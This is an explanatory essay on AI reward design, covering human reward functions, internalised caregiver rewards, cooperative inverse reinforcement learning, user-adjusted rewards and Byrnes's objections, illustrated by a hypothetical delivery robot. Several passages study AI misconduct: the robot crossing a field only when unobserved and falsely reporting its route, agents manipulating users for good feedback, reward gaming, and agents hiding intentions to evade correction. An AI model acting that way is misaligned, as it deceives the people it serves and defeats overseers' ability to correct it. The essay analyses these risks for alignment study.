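In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2021) describes a person's reward function as an innate disposition to treat certain things as good or bad for the purpose of learning. Food, sex and some social interactions count as good, and injury and illness as bad. Ice cream, books, sports and particular friendships aren't rewards in this sense, because people have to learn to value them, and what they learn depends on their circumstances.

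An agent's counterpart of a learned value is its estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation. That estimate can depend on anything the agent perceives, even if the reward itself depends on only a few features. Suppose the delivery robot loses 1 point for each minute and 5 points whenever somebody objects to what it's doing. A short cut across the field on Orchard Lane saves a minute, and 30% of crossings bring an objection. If the robot keeps track of its position, it can learn that crossing is worth

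1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.5

compared with going around. It now avoids the field, although neither of its rewards mentions fields.

The robot doesn't need to know that the field is a burial ground, because the newcomers know and can object. Its list of features is fixed, but it learns from each objection something new about what matters to people its designers had never heard of.

Butlin raises two doubts about the first step of the argument. The first is that people probably use several learning systems, which may have different reward functions. This would be a minor problem, since each system's set of reward features could still be fixed. The more serious doubt is that reinforcement learning may be a poor model of how people come to value things. If so, there may be no human reward function for designers to copy.

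For the third step, *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that norms spread partly because approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a rival view, in which people have dedicated mental mechanisms for detecting local rules, following them and punishing those who don't. On that view, a liking for approval would not be enough for an agent. But these mechanisms would also be inborn and general, so the two views disagree mainly about what belongs on the short list, not about whether a short list can work.

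### When nobody is watching

The robot's new habit depends on how likely it is to be seen. Suppose anyone who sees the robot cross will object, and somebody is there 30% of the time during the day but only 5% at night. At night the shortcut is worth 1 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.75, so the robot takes it. It will cross whenever the chance of an objection is below 20%.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner studied this problem with a simulated learner and a caregiver. The learner moves around a 5-by-5 grid with three randomly placed obstacles. It loses 0.045 points for each move forward, and the caregiver gives it 0.4 points when it reaches a green square. After 6,000 rounds the caregiver leaves. An ordinary learner soon stops going to the green square, because it now loses points by moving and earns none for getting there.

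Their solution is a second neural network that learns to predict the caregiver's reward from the state of the grid and the learner's action. The learner's total reward is

U = R_environment + P × R_caregiver + (1 − P) × R_internal,

where P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. With this internal reward, the learner kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

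The internal reward also helped in harder settings. Learners first trained with one obstacle. After losing their caregiver, they practised for another 6,000 rounds with five obstacles. They did better than learners that had stopped learning when the caregiver left (p < 0.05), and not significantly worse than learners that still received the caregiver's true reward (p = 0.32). Predicting whether one move will earn praise is easier than planning a whole route, so the internal reward can still be accurate in a maze where the old plan fails.

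In another version, the caregiver rewarded the learner when a second player reached the green square. A boulder blocked that player's way, and only the learner could move it. The learner kept clearing the path after the caregiver left, including in grids it hadn't seen before. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a caregiver who rewarded moving the boulder instead, which might seem more natural, would have taught the learner that moving boulders was the goal.

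The method works badly if the caregiver leaves too soon. When the internal network had only a twelfth of the usual data, the learner's internal reward went up while it reached the green square less and less often, because it had found loops that its faulty internal reward scored highly. Each doubling of the feedback cut the network's prediction error by about a factor of ten. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a learner is ready for independence when the improvement from one more piece of feedback would be too small to justify giving it.

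These experiments only partly support the fourth step. The green square is always visible to the network, and the caregiver always wants the same thing. The experiments introduce a new task by using five obstacles instead of one, but they don't introduce a second caregiver who prefers a different colour. A learner that had internalised the first caregiver's preference would presumably keep heading for green until the second had given it enough feedback to change.

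The same method could help the delivery robot. If it trained an internal reward only on crossings that people saw, it would learn a penalty of about 5 points for every crossing and apply it at night too. But it would have to know when people were there. If it treated crossing an empty street as a crossing nobody objected to, the penalty would shrink towards the average over all crossings.

### An agent that wants only what the person wants

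The shortest possible list of social drives has one entry, which is to give the person whatever they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as it watches the person. If the person wants coffee, the robot aims to get coffee for the person, not for itself.

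In their example, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person's reward is

θ × (number of paperclips) + (1 − θ) × (number of staples),

where θ is between 0 and 1 and the robot at first considers every value equally likely. The person goes first and makes two items. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. The robot does best by acting on its average estimate of θ:

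| The person makes | Robot's estimate of θ | Value of 90 staples | Value of 50 of each | Value of 90 paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1/6 | 75 | 50 | 15 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| Two paperclips | 5/6 | 15 | 50 | 75 |

The game also gives the person a reason to teach the robot. Someone with a θ of 0.49 slightly prefers staples, so making two staples is worth 1.02 to her and making one of each is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, the robot will make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. She does better to make one of each, because she gives up 0.02 points at first and gains about 4 from what the robot makes.

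This robot's only goal is to satisfy the person's wishes, but its hypotheses about those wishes still depend on features, which can be incomplete. If she also wants it to use recycled wire, the robot won't favor that wire, because every possible θ gives 90 staples the same score whichever wire they contain. If she makes two paperclips only because the recycled wire is too thick for staples, the robot will conclude that she prefers paperclips.

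More observation won't correct this. The robot updates its beliefs with

P(θ | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | θ) × P(θ),

and a reward function outside its set of hypotheses has a starting probability of zero. Zero multiplied by anything is still zero, however clearly she shows what she wants.

The game's definition allows a much wider set of hypotheses, since the reward can depend on anything in the state of the world, but a wider set is harder to teach. In a simulated navigation task by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features that the person and the robot both knew in advance. Demonstrations designed to teach always did better than demonstrations that simply earned the most reward, but on two of three measures the advantage was smaller with 10 features.

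"Whatever the person wants" is ambiguous too. Butlin says it could mean several things, including what people choose, what they judge to be good, the values their brains have learned and their inborn rewards. A smoker who is trying to quit wants a cigarette in some of these senses but not in others. Butlin proposes that a target for an agent is good if a life that scores highly on it would be good for the person. Inborn rewards do fairly well on this test if they include friendship and learning. They do badly if the reward is pleasure itself, because stimulating the brain directly would then score very highly. The designers have to choose between these meanings before the robot can start learning.

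### Rewards that users adjust

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose something between a fixed list of reward features and an open one. They want agents to learn mostly from the consequences of their actions, not from raters who judge an action before its outcome is known. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was good, which is more useful than an expert's opinion of the recipe. Agents could also learn from many other signals in the world, such as exam results, heart rates, profits and carbon dioxide levels.

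A neural network would choose and combine these signals to suit each user. For "improve my fitness" it might use heart rate, sleep and steps, and for "help me learn Spanish" it might use exam results. The user's satisfaction then adjusts the network, which gives two levels of optimisation:

- lower level: find the behaviour π(φ) that maximises the reward R_φ
- upper level: choose the settings φ so that π(φ) gets the best feedback from the user

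The upper level has one fixed feature, the user's feedback. The lower level can use any signal the agent measures, including features it derives from raw observations. The designers therefore wouldn't have to list everything people care about, as long as unhappy users noticed what was wrong and the agent could measure it.

Silver and Sutton apply this to the worry about an agent that turns the world into paperclips. They expect signs of human concern to change the agent's reward function before it gets that far. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody games the system. They accept that this approach doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

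### Byrnes's objections

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful agents will probably learn in roughly this way, but thinks the proposal would make them dangerous. An agent with the fitness reward could force its user to exercise, or attach the step counter to a paint shaker. Adding the user's feedback to the reward gives the agent a reason to force or manipulate the user into giving good feedback.

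Byrnes thinks adjusting the reward doesn't help if every available setting is bad. He imagines a system that sets weights on 100 signals and calls it "a 100-dimensional snake pit". His argument depends mostly on the claim that every setting is bad, which he supports with examples, not a proof. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems on incomplete objectives give him some support, but they assume that the agent optimises fully and that what people care about competes with what the agent's objective measures.

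Byrnes accepts that trial and error works today: when an agent misbehaves, its programmers turn it off, change the reward and try again. He expects this to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding what it intends to do. In their paperclip example, Silver and Sutton assume that people can still correct the agent when they become concerned. They concede that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods, but they hope the slowness of real-world experiments will act as a brake. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about very capable agents. For a delivery robot that residents can switch off, adjusting the reward through feedback seems sensible.

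Byrnes also doesn't aim the objection at the language models of 2025, which he thinks got most of their behaviour from human text. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) argues that specification failures will return in the next kind of AI because its reward functions will be written in code, not natural language. A designer could reply that a language model can grade behaviour against written criteria. Byrnes thinks that putting a learning system inside the reward function changes how an agent games it but doesn't stop the gaming. The models that learned to praise their own answers to a grader are a mild example.

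### What human social drives would add

Byrnes thinks the human brain has a fixed reward function with dozens of inborn drives, including a few social ones that make most people care about others. Without those social drives, learning about a norm doesn't make anyone want to follow it. For example, someone who sees Ahmed queue for ice cream learns that queueing gets you ice cream. A person with no social drives will queue only if they want ice cream, while most people are also inclined to copy others, especially people they admire.

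In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes calls one of these drives "Approval Reward". It makes people feel good when their friends and idols feel good about them or what they're doing, and bad when they disapprove. The drive is the same everywhere, but it can make people honest, ruthless, tidy or scruffy, depending on who is around them. It also gives some people's approval more weight than others', which is why 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds.

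Byrnes thinks the drive also works when a person is alone, because imagining a friend's approval gives a faint version of the same reward. He guesses that people may do this thousands of times a day, and that it is part of what we call pride. The imagined approval would serve a similar purpose to Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's internal reward, but it comes from imagining other people rather than from a separate prediction of their feedback.

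A drive for approval may not be enough on its own. A reader of Byrnes's post asked how punishment for breaking norms could have started. If nobody punishes dishonesty yet, punishing it doesn't show anyone that you value honesty, so it earns no approval. Byrnes answered that people first get angry with those who make their lives worse, and that others learn to read this anger as a sign of what a person values. Punishing someone can win approval only after others have learned this. If he is right, an agent meant to enforce norms as people do would need at least one more drive.

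### What approval leaves out

An agent can win approval by deception or flattery. Suppose the delivery robot crosses the field unseen and reports that it took Hill Road. The residents perceive exactly what they would if the report were true, so they approve just as much. By the identical-features argument, no weight on approval can make the robot prefer the honest outcome, and crossing the field saves it a minute. The drive for approval causes the same problem in people, and Byrnes lists lying, sugar-coating and sycophancy among its effects.

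Getting feedback after the event, as Silver and Sutton prefer, helps somewhat, because people who have eaten a cake can judge it for themselves and are harder to flatter about it. An internal reward helps with hidden crossings, because it can use the robot's own data on where it went, even if nobody else has that information. But if the residents rewarded flattering reports during training, the internal reward will reward flattery too.

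Copying human drives more closely might give better results, but nobody knows how to do it. Byrnes says that the brain cells in his theory are hypothetical and that he doesn't yet know how the social part of the reward function works. A rough copy could be dangerous, because good upbringing may not be able to make up for even a small difference in inborn drives. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people have social drives that make them care about others for their own sake. Sociopaths understand other people's feelings well, but he cites a case in which teaching one about empathy only made him better at faking it.

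Even a robot with a perfect copy of human social drives would acquire the prejudices of the people around it. Suppose 40 longtime residents dislike the newcomers and cheer when the robot crosses the newcomers' burial ground. Each cheer adds 1 point to the robot's reward. Five newcomers object, and each objection subtracts 5. The robot gains 40 − 25 = 15 points and learns to cross on purpose. Children in societies that allowed slavery presumably learned to accept it through the same drives that lead other children to reject it. A designer could give more weight to the people an action affects, but the robot would then need another feature to identify them.

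In the comments on Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton, one reader asked what would stop a group from admiring one another as much as possible. Byrnes said he couldn't be sure, but suggested that people compete for attention. If two boys want to impress each other, one with facts about trains and the other with facts about dinosaurs, they can't both talk at once. AI agents that could hold many conversations at the same time might not face that limit.

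Byrnes compared building agents with human-like drives to leaving the future to the next generation, whose choices nobody can predict either. The reader replied that this has worked only because later generations could repair earlier mistakes, and that powerful technology could make a mistake permanent. The reader also objected that if there are objective moral truths, an agent's ability to discover them matters more than the drives it starts with. Byrnes agreed that a single powerful agent with such drives would be an irreversible gamble. He thought such agents would have one advantage over people, because programmers could turn down a drive such as the desire for status, but he defended the idea only as possibly the least bad option.
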